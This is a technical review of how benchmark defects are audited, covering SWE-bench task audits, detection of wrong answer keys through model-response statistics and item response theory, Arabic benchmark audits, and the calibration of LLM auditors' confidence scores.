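Another test measured ExLabel's effect on training, without relying on labels for individual tasks. ExLabel filtered a set of 5,000 training tasks, and a small model was trained on successful solutions to the tasks that remained. The model solved 66.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 57.6% after filtering with SPICE and 54.4% with no filter. This suggests that ExLabel removes tasks that are bad for training. The evidence is weaker for benchmark auditing, because ExLabel learned its standard from the same ratings that were used to create SWE-bench Verified.

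### Different rubrics, different defects

Agreement improves greatly when raters answer a narrower question. In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) asked only whether an issue matches the code change that supplies its reference solution and tests. Under their rubric, an issue is incomplete if a project maintainer had to ask for missing information or if later discussion changed the request. Two annotators rated 2,738 tasks this way and reached a kappa of 0.91. They looked for recorded events, whereas OpenAI's raters had to imagine what a competent developer could infer.

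PAIChecker, their auditor, does well by this standard. Three agents look for different kinds of mismatch in the project's discussions, a fourth checks their evidence, and a fifth compares the claims with the code. On SWE-Gym, PAIChecker with Gemini 3.1 Pro had a precision and recall of 91%, compared with 61% precision and 45% recall for Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex.

A clear rubric can still misjudge whether an item is fair. Wang, Xu and He count a task as misaligned if an earlier code change had already fixed part of the problem, even though the remaining task may be fair. They found only one task in SWE-bench Verified whose tests demand an unstated literal value, but ExLabel's developers found such demands common enough among tests rated adequate to remove them as a group.

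Wang, Xu and He compared PAIChecker with SPICE on 644 tasks. SPICE flagged 143, PAIChecker flagged 281, and both flagged 78, only slightly more than the 62 or so expected if they had flagged tasks independently. Some of the disagreement must come from errors by either tool, but the tools also check for different problems. For example, only PAIChecker flagged a task whose reference solution introduced a new bug, and only SPICE flagged one in which the code used a different function name from the issue, a mismatch that Wang, Xu and He consider harmless.

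The same problem makes published defect rates hard to compare. The research organisation Epoch AI put the share of flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified at 5–10%, partly because three raters had already checked each one. Other reviews of the same 500 tasks produced higher figures.

| Review | What counts as a defect | Share of SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Incorrect, ambiguous or impossible task | 5–10% (estimate) |
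| Wang, Xu and He | Issue and code change don't match | 13.6% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Fault that makes the task extremely hard or impossible | At least 16.4% (138 tasks reviewed) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests reject some reasonable correct solution | 23.4% (flagged by two models) |

An auditor could score well against one of these standards and badly against another, so a developer has to choose the standard that fits the decision before measuring accuracy. If the decision is whether to keep or drop an item, the relevant standard is whether the grader would fail a correct response or pass a wrong one.

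### Overly strict tests in clear cases

The last figure in the table comes from Aggarwal and Hu's auditor, which flags a task only if both of its models judge it defective. They developed the prompt on 138 tasks and tested the auditor on 206 others. The defective tasks were SWE-bench tasks whose tests all three of OpenAI's raters had said might reject valid solutions, and SWE-Bench Pro tasks that other researchers had repaired. The sound tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All three raters had approved their tests, and at least 90% of the top 30 agents had solved them with varied code.

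| Auditor | Recall (112 defective tasks) | False positive rate (94 sound tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Both models must flag | 89% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 89% | 4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 94% | 18% |

These are the best results of any auditor against OpenAI's ratings. Requiring both models to agree removed most of GPT's false positives but gave the same rates as Claude alone, so on these tasks the second model added cost without improving the result. Recall was 97% on the SWE-bench tasks and 78% on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, whose longer instructions state more of what the tests check.

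The test contains only clear cases, as Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge. The two models agreed well on it (a kappa of 0.82) but less well on all of SWE-bench Verified (0.61), where they disagreed about whether to flag 87 of the 500 tasks. The error rates on such borderline tasks are unknown and probably higher than on the test.

Some tasks may have been wrongly labeled sound. Both models flagged four of the tasks with that label, and in each they identified a specific choice, such as the order of a list, that the tests require but the issue leaves open. Nearly every top agent happened to make that choice. Agents may also know such details from training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model recalled a parameter name from a project's release notes, although the issue never required that parameter. A high pass rate is therefore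 weaker evidence that a test is fair if the tasks were public before the agents were trained.

On the full benchmarks, the two models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. The top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 88% of the others. The gap remained above 50 percentage points when Aggarwal and Hu compared tasks of similar difficulty, so the flags mark something that makes agents fail. They had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks that they could treat as sound, so the false positive rate on that benchmark is unknown.

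An auditor can also agree with human raters that a task is defective but identify the wrong fault. Aggarwal and Hu cite Jongwon Park (2026), who found that counting any flag on a defective task as a detection overstates recall by up to 54 percentage points. The problem was milder for PAIChecker with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which correctly judged whether a task had a defect 92% of the time but named exactly the right set of defects in only 85% of tasks.

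### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro began with an automatic filter, which examined the instructions, tests and agents' attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286 as potentially broken. Two separate reviews then covered only those 286. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task.

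| Stage | Tasks | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the automatic filter | 286 | 39.1% |
| Judged broken by agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Judged broken by engineers | 249 | 34.1% |

If the engineers were right, the first filter had a precision of 87%, which is high for an automatic filter. The agents' and researcher's judgments would put it at 70%. The engineers formed their own view before they could read the filter's analysis, but they knew that every task was under suspicion, which may have made them more likely to find fault.

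The engineers and agents also disagreed about what was wrong with some tasks. Their categories overlapped in 74% of cases, and engineers more often assigned several categories to one task. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which were the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The agents may have found fewer of these because a test that checks too little, unlike one that is too strict, produces no failed attempts to investigate.

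Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the audit cannot show what share of them are broken or what the filter's recall is. OpenAI in effect counted all 445 as sound when it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. If one in ten of them were broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%.

Some of the 445 unflagged tasks are probably broken. Aggarwal and Hu's auditor missed ten of the 45 repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks in its test, or 22%. If OpenAI's filter missed the same share, about 70 broken tasks escaped review in addition to the 249 that the engineers judged broken, for a total of about 320. The filter is a different tool and also looked for other defects, so the true number could be quite different. To find it, engineers would have to review a random sample of the 445 by the same standard as the flagged tasks.

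## Auditing questions with fixed answers

An auditor can look for defects in a coding task by comparing the instruction with the tests and running the tests. But an exam question may come with only a letter as its answer. If the answer key for a chemistry question is B and the correct answer is C, the auditor has no other file to check the key against and can find the error only by working out the chemistry.

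### Solving the question to check the key

An auditor that has to solve each question will flag some sound ones because its own answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's four-option questions have a wrong key, the auditor flags every question where its answer differs from the key, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options. An auditor that answers 98% of the questions correctly then catches over 99% of the wrong keys, with a precision of 72%. One that answers 80% correctly still catches 93% of them, but it flags a fifth of the sound questions, so its precision is only 20%. On a benchmark that is hard for the auditor, most flags may therefore be the auditor's own mistakes. Real auditors would probably also catch fewer wrong keys than this, because they can choose the same tempting wrong option as the person who wrote the key.

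A worked solution helps an auditor, since checking an argument usually takes less skill than producing one. GSM8K supplies a solution with every question. In one question, four girls raise $750, $430, $700 and $300 for a carnival, but the solution adds 400 instead of 300 and gets 2,280. An auditor can find that error just by checking the sum against the amounts in the question.

Other answer keys depend on facts that can't be derived by reasoning. When Gema and colleagues re-examined MMLU, their experts needed outside sources for almost every question in the Global Facts subject. For a question about perceived corruption in Ethiopian political parties in 2013, two respectable sources disagreed. The experts also traced questions to the original exam or textbook where they could, which an auditor with only the item's text cannot do. Human annotators' agreement on which questions had errors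 also varied by subject. It was perfect for formal logic (a kappa of 1.0) but lower for human sexuality (0.64).

### Early tests on MMLU

Gema and colleagues used their 5,700 re-annotated questions to test four models from 2024 as auditors: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Each model labelled every question "ok" or "not ok". The team tried prompts with only an instruction and prompts that added examples of each error type, a request for step-by-step reasoning, or five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia or a collection of web passages. Claude 3 Opus scored highest on F2, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision.

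| Claude 3 Opus with | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 27.1 | 27.0 | 27.7 |
| Examples and step-by-step reasoning | 48.9 | 24.0 | 40.3 |
| Instruction and Wikipedia paragraphs | 82.6 | 28.7 | 41.9 |

Retrieval tripled recall but hardly changed F1, so precision must have fallen, from roughly 27% to 17%. These figures are estimates because the published scores appear to be averages over subjects. The retrieved text mainly made the model flag more questions. Just over 9% of the sample had errors, so an auditor that flagged every question would have scored an F2 of roughly 30. More than half of the 30 combinations of model and prompt did no better than that.

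Gema and colleagues concluded that models could not yet produce a high-quality dataset on their own. Current models are several generations newer and encode far more knowledge, so the paper's scores are mainly of historical interest. But one problem it describes does not depend on knowledge. MMLU's law questions are based on United States law without specifying it, and an auditor that also assumes United States law will not notice the omission.

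### A judge that also sees responses

The judge that Truong and colleagues designed receives the question, the official key, and several models' responses with their grades. Its prompt sets out three steps:

1. Solve the question and compare the result with the key.
2. Look for wording that allows more than one reasonable interpretation.
3. Check whether the grader marked any correct response wrong.

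The judge then labels the question valid or invalid. For an invalid question, it also names one of three faults (wrong key, ambiguous question or grading issue) and gives a reason of at most 15 words for an expert to check.

The responses matter most for the third step, because some grading faults can't be found from the question and key alone. On the HELM leaderboard, the GSM8K grader takes the last number in a response and compares it with the key as text. For a question about the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, the key is 7, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

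Truong and colleagues tested the judge on the first 100 GSM8K questions, with OpenAI's o1 as the underlying model. Human reviewers found about 30% of the questions invalid. The published breakdown is consistent with 28 grading issues, one wrong answer key and one ambiguous question.

### What the 98% counts

Truong and colleagues report that the judge identified invalid questions with 98% precision. With only 30 invalid questions, the judge's flags could not have had that precision. If the judge caught all 30, its precision would be 100% with no false flags and 96.8% with one. A precision that rounds to 98% requires about 40 correct flags for each wrong one. The summary by Stanford AI Lab repeats the 98% figure without defining it.

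The figure is most likely the judge's accuracy, meaning that it classified 98 of the 100 questions correctly. Between 94% and 100% of its flags would then be correct. But the prompt codes valid questions as 1 and invalid ones as 0, so the figure could also be the precision of the "valid" verdicts. In that case, the judge must have missed one faulty question and wrongly flagged at least five of the 70 sound ones, and at most 85% of its flags would be correct.

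Even on the better reading, the trial hardly tests whether a model can check a key, because only one key was wrong. The 28 grading issues share a cause, a grader that compares numbers as text, so a developer could probably fix most of them with one code change. GSM8K is also easy for a model like o1, and Truong and colleagues themselves expect the judge to find wrong keys and ambiguous questions on benchmarks where leading models score almost perfectly. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge would work on harder benchmarks.

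### When strong models fail and weak ones pass

Developers can also find faulty questions by comparing how strong and weak models score on them, without asking a model to review the questions. If an answer key is wrong, strong models will tend to agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong, while weaker models that guess will sometimes match the key. A question that weak models pass more often than strong ones is therefore suspect.

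The *item-total correlation* measures this. It is the correlation between models' results on one question (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and their total scores. In the invented example below, six models have taken a 100-question exam.

| Model | Total score | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
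| D | 60 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Item-total correlation | | 0.83 | −0.68 | 0.65 | undefined |

For pass-or-fail results, the correlation is

*r* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *M*₁ and *M*₀ are the average totals of the models that passed and failed, *s* is the standard deviation of all the totals (17.1 here), and *p* is the share that passed. On question 2, the models that passed average 53.3 and those that failed average 76.7. With *p* = 0.5, this gives −23.3 / 17.1 × 0.5 = −0.68, so an expert should look at the question.

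Question 3 is hard, but its correlation is positive because the strongest model passed. Question 4 might have a wrong key or be too hard for all six models. The correlation is undefined when all models fail or all pass, so the method can't help with those questions.

Truong and colleagues explain why results on a sound question should correlate positively with models' total scores. Researchers usually rank models by their average scores. If that average captures everything the results show about a model's ability, then all the questions must measure one ability, and a more able model must have a better chance of answering each one correctly. Results on any two questions then cannot be negatively correlated, and each question correlates positively with the total. Real benchmarks only approximate this. A sound grammar question in a mathematics exam could have a negative correlation because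 the models that are good at grammar are not the ones that are good at mathematics.

For their main test, the team ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by a related measure, the average correlation between a question and all the others. Experts then checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. In the best case, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. In GSM8K, the expert found 16 invalid questions that an earlier manual revision had missed.

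One flagged item, from the AI safety benchmark AIR-Bench, was meant to test whether models avoid stereotypes. Its prompt was a request, in mock Australian slang, for a character who is a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". "Bird" can be slang for a woman, and models that missed this meaning wrote about actual birds and scored better.

### Item response theory

Land and Bikel fit a curve to each question instead of calculating one correlation. In *item response theory*, a method from educational testing, the chance that a model of ability *θ* matches the key is

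*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*)).

Here *σ* is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The floor *c* allows for lucky guesses. The ceiling *d* is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key, so it should be near 1 for a sound question, even a hard one, and low for a question with a wrong key.

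For each question, they fit the curve twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0. In the second fit, a model's chance of matching the key falls towards zero as its ability rises. The better the second curve fits compared with the first, the more suspicious the question. They applied this method to the answers of 114 models on about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks have factual questions, and others ask models to choose the best of several responses. The table compares their score with simpler signals from the same data.

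| Signal | Precision in top 100 | Precision in top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Item response theory score | 98% | 95% |
| Share of the ten best models that miss the key | 89% | 91.5% |
| Low correlation with results on other items | 98% | 88% |
| Share of all models that miss the key | 80% | 73.5% |

The labels behind these figures came from GPT-5.4, not human experts. It judged whether each key was wrong after reading several strong models' assessments of the key and the leading alternative. The signal also flags keys that strong models reject, so a sound key that they all wrongly reject could count as a correct detection. The 95% therefore measures how well the method predicts the verdict of a panel of models, and its precision by expert standards is unknown.

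The method also misses many faults. It gave a positive score to 874 items, and GPT-5.4 classed 81% of them as mislabelled or as having no single best answer. GPT-5.4 put 3% of the roughly 18,000 unflagged items in the same two classes, which amounts to some 550 faults, so recall was only a little over half. Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel had set aside the 8% of items on which every generative model gave the same answer, most of which every model got right.

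### Replacing the wrong options

Another approach uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, measured how confident three small open-weight models were and how they spread the remaining probability over the other options. The spread was useful for comparing whole benchmarks but not for finding bad questions, because its rankings of individual questions were almost unrelated from one model to another.

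One audit looked for individual faults by replacing every wrong option with the name of an unrelated city, which should make the answer marked correct obvious, and flagging the questions that models still missed. It flagged 30 of 4,000 questions from four benchmarks. The replacement itself had caused 21 of these failures, for example in questions that ask which option is *not* a mammal, where any city is correct. The other nine questions appeared to have real faults, including answer options that file conversion had changed from fractions into dates.

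Song and Park then compared the flags with expert labels for 373 MMLU questions, nine of which the experts considered flawed. The city test flagged two questions, both correctly, for a recall of 22%. Adding flags from a language model, GPT-4o mini, raised the total to 11, four of them correct (36% precision and 44% recall). These percentages are very uncertain because they rest on only nine flawed questions.

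The low recall is not surprising, because the city test replaces the options that would reveal many faults. In one MMLU question about the meaning of a "parsimonious" statistical model, the key is "includes too many variables", the opposite of the correct meaning. A model will probably still choose that key if the other options are cities. The test also can't find a question with two correct options, since it replaces one of them with a city.

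### Signals from a pilot run

A developer can collect all these signals before release by running models on the draft questions, but some signals need far more models than others. For response statistics, Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Chance has a large effect when there are fewer models. If results on a question had nothing to do with ability, its correlation would be −0.3 or lower about one time in five with ten models, but less than one time in a hundred with 70. Models from the same family also make similar mistakes, so 70 models provide less information than 70 unrelated test-takers would.

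Counting how many strong models disagree with the answer key seems the better choice for a small pilot, because it needs only about ten models and was nearly as precise as the full method over the top 200 in Land and Bikel's comparison. A judge can also check the responses from any pilot for grading faults. The city test needs only a few small models whose probabilities the developer can read.

Models can't have memorised unreleased questions unless the question writer copied them from a public source. This helps the audit, because a model that has memorised a public benchmark may give the same wrong answer as the key, which hides the error. Gema and colleagues suspected this in MMLU's law and formal logic subjects, where models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones.

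*IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a paper on a benchmark about Islamic scholarship, describes three automatic checks on the results of the benchmark's pilot. The checks flagged comprehension questions that didn't match their passage, items on which two leading models both scored low, and items on which the two models grading free-form answers disagreed widely. Experts found 350 items sound and corrected 112. If those 462 were all the flagged items, precision was 24%, and the experts had to read only about 13% of the benchmark to find faults in 3.2% of it. That is reasonable when humans review the flagged items, but dropping them all automatically would have removed about three sound items for each faulty one.

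### Two audits of Arabic benchmarks

Larger projects combine model judgements with human review. QIMMA is a leaderboard of 14 Arabic benchmarks with over 52,000 items. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each question on ten one-point criteria. If either score was below seven, or the scores differed a lot, native Arabic speakers reviewed the question. The team's announcement, *QIMMA قِمّة ⛰*, describes a riskier rule, in which questions that both models scored below seven were dropped immediately and people reviewed only those that one model had rejected. Neither account gives the number of flagged questions or how often reviewers upheld a flag, so the models' precision is unknown.

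The scoring may also be too lenient on questions with wrong answer keys. A question has to fail at least four criteria to score below seven, and a clearly written question with a wrong key might fail only one or two.

In *Jais 3*, the Jais Team audited benchmarks using a stricter question and stronger models. The team first ran the strongest baseline models on each benchmark and selected every item that at least one missed. Three auditor models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) then examined each selected item's question, options and key. They rated a fault "solvable" if the keyed answer was still clearly correct, and "significant" if it prevented reliable answering or scoring. The team removed an item only if all three auditors reported a significant fault, though not necessarily the same one.

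This removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%. For about half of the removed items, at least two auditors gave a wrong answer key as the reason. Seven of the benchmarks had also been through QIMMA's checks, in some form.

| Benchmark | Removed by QIMMA | Removed by the Jais Team |
|---|---|---|
| MedAraBench | 33 of 4,960 (0.7%) | 896 of 4,927 (18.2%) |
| ArabicMMLU | 436 of 14,163 (3.1%) | 765 of 14,455 (5.3%) |
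| PalmX | 25 of 3,001 (0.8%) | 37 of 985 (3.8%) |
| FannOrFlop | 43 of 6,984 (0.6%) | 230 of 6,984 (3.3%) |
| GAT | 1 of 13,986 (0.01%) | 199 of 7,017 mathematics items (2.8%) |
| ArabCulture | 7 of 3,482 (0.2%) | 73 of 3,482 (2.1%) |
| AraDiCE-Culture | 0 of 180 (0%) | 1 of 180 (0.6%) |

The difference is largest for MedAraBench, a set of medical questions. The Jais Team started with 4,927 items, the same number QIMMA had kept, and removed almost a fifth of them. Either QIMMA had passed hundreds of faulty questions, or the newer audit removed many sound ones. Arabic speakers reviewed a random sample of the removed items, but the team's account of the audit doesn't give their rate of agreement.

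Scores on MedAraBench rose by an average of 9 points after the removals, and Gemini's rose by 14. A 14-point rise means Gemini had matched the answer key on at most 22% of the removed questions, little or no better than guessing. Wrong keys would produce such a low match rate, but the rate doesn't confirm that the keys were wrong. The team had selected questions that strong models missed, and Gemini was one of the auditors, so its own errors could have contributed to the removals.

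Selecting items in this way saves money, but *Jais 3* acknowledges that the audit can't detect a defect in an item if all the selected models match the answer key. In one removed item, from an Arabic translation of GSM8K, a child copies out the alphabet several times, and the solver has to count the letters. The keyed answer, 130, is based on the 26 letters of English, but a reader of the Arabic text would use the 28 letters of Arabic and get 140. If every selected model had remembered the English original and answered 130, no auditor would have seen the question.

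The opposite rule, discarding questions that models can't answer, can lose sound questions. To build the Arabic Broad Benchmark, *ABBL* automatically dropped every sampled question that neither GPT-4.1 nor Gemini 2.5 could answer, which removed more than half of the pool before any person looked at it. Some of those questions surely had wrong answer keys, but others may have been sound and simply too hard for both models. A benchmark most needs to keep these hard questions as models improve.

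## Obtaining and calibrating a confidence score

To judge whether it is safe to act on a flag for a possibly faulty item without review, a developer needs a score that rises with the chance that the auditor is right. The simplest way to get one is to ask the auditor for a probability. Before using the answer, the developer has to know what event the probability refers to and how often findings with that score turn out to be real.

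### Four questions behind one number

An auditor that reports a confidence of 0.9 could be answering any of four questions:

- Is the defect real?
- How serious is it?
- Is the proposed repair right?
- Is an item with no findings sound?

The answers can differ widely for the same item. In the ScienceAgentBench item that asks for SMILES strings but checks for drug names, the defect is almost certain and makes correct responses fail. The right repair is much less certain, because it depends on whether the item should test chemical notation.

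BenchGuard's score applies only to the first question. BenchGuard records severity in a separate field and gives no score for the recommended repair. A developer who wants to apply repairs automatically would need to ask for a second probability for the repair and test it against repairs that experts accepted or rejected.

Even "is the defect real?" can mean either that the code does what the auditor describes or that what it does is a fault. An auditor can be sure that a BixBench program drops samples KL3 and WL3 but not know whether dropping them was a mistake. Many of the weak complaints about BixBench describe the grader's code correctly but are wrong about the harm. It is safer to ask for the probability that the defect would make a correct response fail or a wrong one pass, since reviewers can check that with an example.

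An item with no findings has no confidence score. BenchGuard's prompt also instructs the model to omit findings with confidence below 0.3, so an empty report could mean that the model found no problems or that it found several but gave each a low score. To assess these items, a developer could ask the model for the probability that the whole item is sound, then compare these probabilities with human reviews of randomly chosen items.

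The scores of individual findings aren't enough to calculate a score for the item. Suppose an item has two findings, each with a 55% chance of being real. The chance that at least one is real is 80% if the findings are independent, but only 55% if both depend on the same reading of the instruction.

### BenchGuard's confidence bands

Tu and colleagues divide the scale into bands and tell the auditor what evidence each one requires.

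| Score | Label | Evidence required by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80–1.00 | Confirmed | One particular line conflicts with one particular statement in the specification |
| 0.55–0.79 | Likely | A clear discrepancy that takes domain knowledge or a comparison of several passages to establish |
| 0.30–0.54 | Possible | A suspicious pattern that a domain expert has to check |
| Below 0.30 | None | The auditor does not report the finding |

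The label "confirmed" is unfortunate because no person has yet confirmed anything. Linking the bands to evidence is still a good idea, because it gives the model a more concrete criterion than certainty and lets a reviewer check whether the cited lines really conflict.

However, like the "bug" label, the top band is more likely to include contradictions than omissions. The missing refund rule in the shop item does not contradict any sentence in the instruction, so it belongs in the "likely" band at best. A developer who acted only on "confirmed" findings could miss many omissions.

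Tu and colleagues warn that the confidence scores are not calibrated, and they do not report how often the findings in each confidence band were real. They planned to release the findings and their scores with the code. Anyone who also had a verdict on each finding could then calculate those rates. No published audit of benchmark items appears to report accuracy by stated confidence. The closest is Land and Bikel's ranking, which was more precise among its most suspicious items, but it uses the pattern of models' answers, not a stated confidence.

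The BixBench totals allow a rough check. About 35% of the five models' findings were valid, or 47% counting harmless clarifications. An average confidence matching either figure would fall in the "possible" band of a scale that runs up to 1, so the scores were probably too high on average unless the auditors put most of their findings in the lowest band.

A developer who builds a calibration table from BenchGuard's output should not rely on its automatic matching of findings to known issues. The model that does the matching is also given each finding's confidence score. If a high score makes it more likely to accept a match, confidence will look more informative than it is.

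### Three measures of a confidence score

Suppose reviewers check 100 findings from an audit without seeing the scores and get the results below. The counts are invented, and the intervals use Wilson's method.

| Stated confidence | Findings | Real | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40 | 28 | 70% | 55–82% |
| 0.65 | 40 | 22 | 55% | 40–69% |
| 0.40 | 20 | 7 | 35% | 18–57% |

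*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, weighted by the number of findings in each group:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|.

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of findings in group *b* and *N* is the total. The gaps are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, so the error is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13.

Some of that error is chance, since even a perfectly calibrated auditor would show an average error of about 0.06 with groups this small. The evidence of overconfidence is clear only for the top group, where the interval excludes the stated score of 0.90. The intervals for the other two groups include their stated scores.

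The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each finding's confidence *p* and its outcome *y*, which is 1 for a real defect and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = (1 / *N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

Lower scores are better. Taken at face value, the confidence values from the auditor in the example score 0.249. Giving every finding a confidence of 0.57, the overall share of real defects, would score slightly better, at 0.245.

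*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen real finding has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. An uninformative score gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The AUROC in the example is 0.64, so the scores contain some information about which findings are real, though the Brier score alone does not show this.

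A good AUROC is enough for deciding which findings to read first. A developer who wants to drop every item with at least a 90% chance of being defective also needs the scores to be calibrated, so that about 90% of the items given a 90% score are actually defective.

### How models state confidence in related tasks

Without a table for item audits, the best evidence comes from tasks where models judge answers or answer questions themselves. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of responses, one correct and one subtly wrong. Each model picked the better response and stated its confidence. Most were overconfident, some severely. GPT-4o was right on about half of the pairs and had an ECE of 0.39. Qwen3-235B, the most accurate model at 77%, still had an ECE of 0.12.

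Models' confidence seems to change too little with the difficulty of the question. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked models 4,326 short factual questions, first with no answer choices and then with four. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, and its ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.04. The figures suggest that its average confidence was somewhere near 75–80% both times, so ECE seems to have fallen because the questions became easier, rather than because the model got better at judging its own answers. A preregistered study by Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in newer models, which were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. If auditors behave the same way, their scores will be most inflated on difficult benchmarks, where experts' time is also most expensive.

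Newer models vary a lot in the quality of their confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them impossible to answer without having seen a particular place or object. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, but five of the 15 models scored worse than the random-guessing baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then a recent model, had the worst score, 0.367. Opus was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question.

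That is encouraging for BenchGuard, since Opus 4.6 was one of its auditors. But calibration on multiple-choice questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on audits. An auditing model has to decide which defects to report instead of picking the one right option from a list, and a prompt that asks for defects may lead it to report weak ones.

The most recent results are similar. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, and all were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated of them on MMLU-Pro, but on MMMU-Pro its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points. The largest gap among the eight was almost 60 points.

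Models also use very little of the scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on three question sets. The three most common values made up 78–92% of each model's answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right on 85% of those questions. For every model tested, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers slightly better than one from 0 to 100.

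An auditor that behaves like this will use only one or two different scores for most of its findings, and no cutoff can separate findings that share a score. BenchGuard's top band covers scores from 0.80 to 1.00, so it could easily contain most of an auditor's findings.

Confidence scores can rank claims well and still be badly inflated. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a model gave a confidence score to each claim in some short biographies. The scores averaged 0.92 for the 83 supported claims and 0.83 for the five false ones. They ranked the claims fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.88, although five false claims are too few for a precise estimate. Accepting every claim above 0.80 would still have let some of the false ones through.

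The same study shows how faulty labels distort the measurement. Its answer key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, while the model correctly answered eight. Fixing this error and accepting several answers that the grader had wrongly rejected raised accuracy by three or four points and made the models look considerably better calibrated. Audits can have the same problem. If reviewers wrongly rejected four of the 40 findings at 0.90 in the example, the true rate would be 80%, and half of the apparent overconfidence would come from the reviewers' mistakes.

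### Asking for the score in a better way

The wording of the prompt can reduce overconfidence. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had ten models judge whether texts agreed with their sources, a task fairly close to comparing an instruction with a reference program. One version of the prompt warned the model that it had been consistently overconfident in past evaluations. For the newer models, this warning alone lowered calibration error by 3.6 percentage points on average without reducing accuracy.

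A second addition made the model argue for "true", then for "false", and then decide. This spread the scores more widely but barely changed calibration. With both additions, GPT-5.4's calibration error fell from 12.7% to 9.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 10.2% to 8.1%.

Both changes are easy to try in an audit prompt because they need no extra calls. The warning could worsen calibration in a model that already understates its confidence, as Opus 4.6 did on ConfidenceBench. The remaining errors are large enough that a developer would still have to check the scores against reviewed findings.

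### When a confident model contradicts a label

An older experiment comes closer to auditing benchmark items. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's confidence in contradicting a human label predicts that the label is wrong. Each item in their four datasets pairs a source with a text and has a label for whether the two are factually consistent. One item paired a passage describing Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016 with the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent", but the models gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and the experts agreed with the models.

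Four models, including GPT-4, labelled 160 items from each dataset using four different prompts. Their confidence was the average probability they gave to the chosen label, taken from token probabilities rather than from a score the models stated. Two of the researchers then re-examined the items on which the models disagreed with the dataset's label, without seeing either label.

Dividing the published error rates by the disagreement rates shows that the models were right in about 46% of all disagreements. When their confidence exceeded 95%, they were right in over two-thirds. Confidence was therefore useful for deciding which labels to check first, but it was far too high, since a calibrated score above 95% would mean at least 19 in 20 of those labels were wrong. The same trend appeared in a set of summaries rated by crowd workers and experts.

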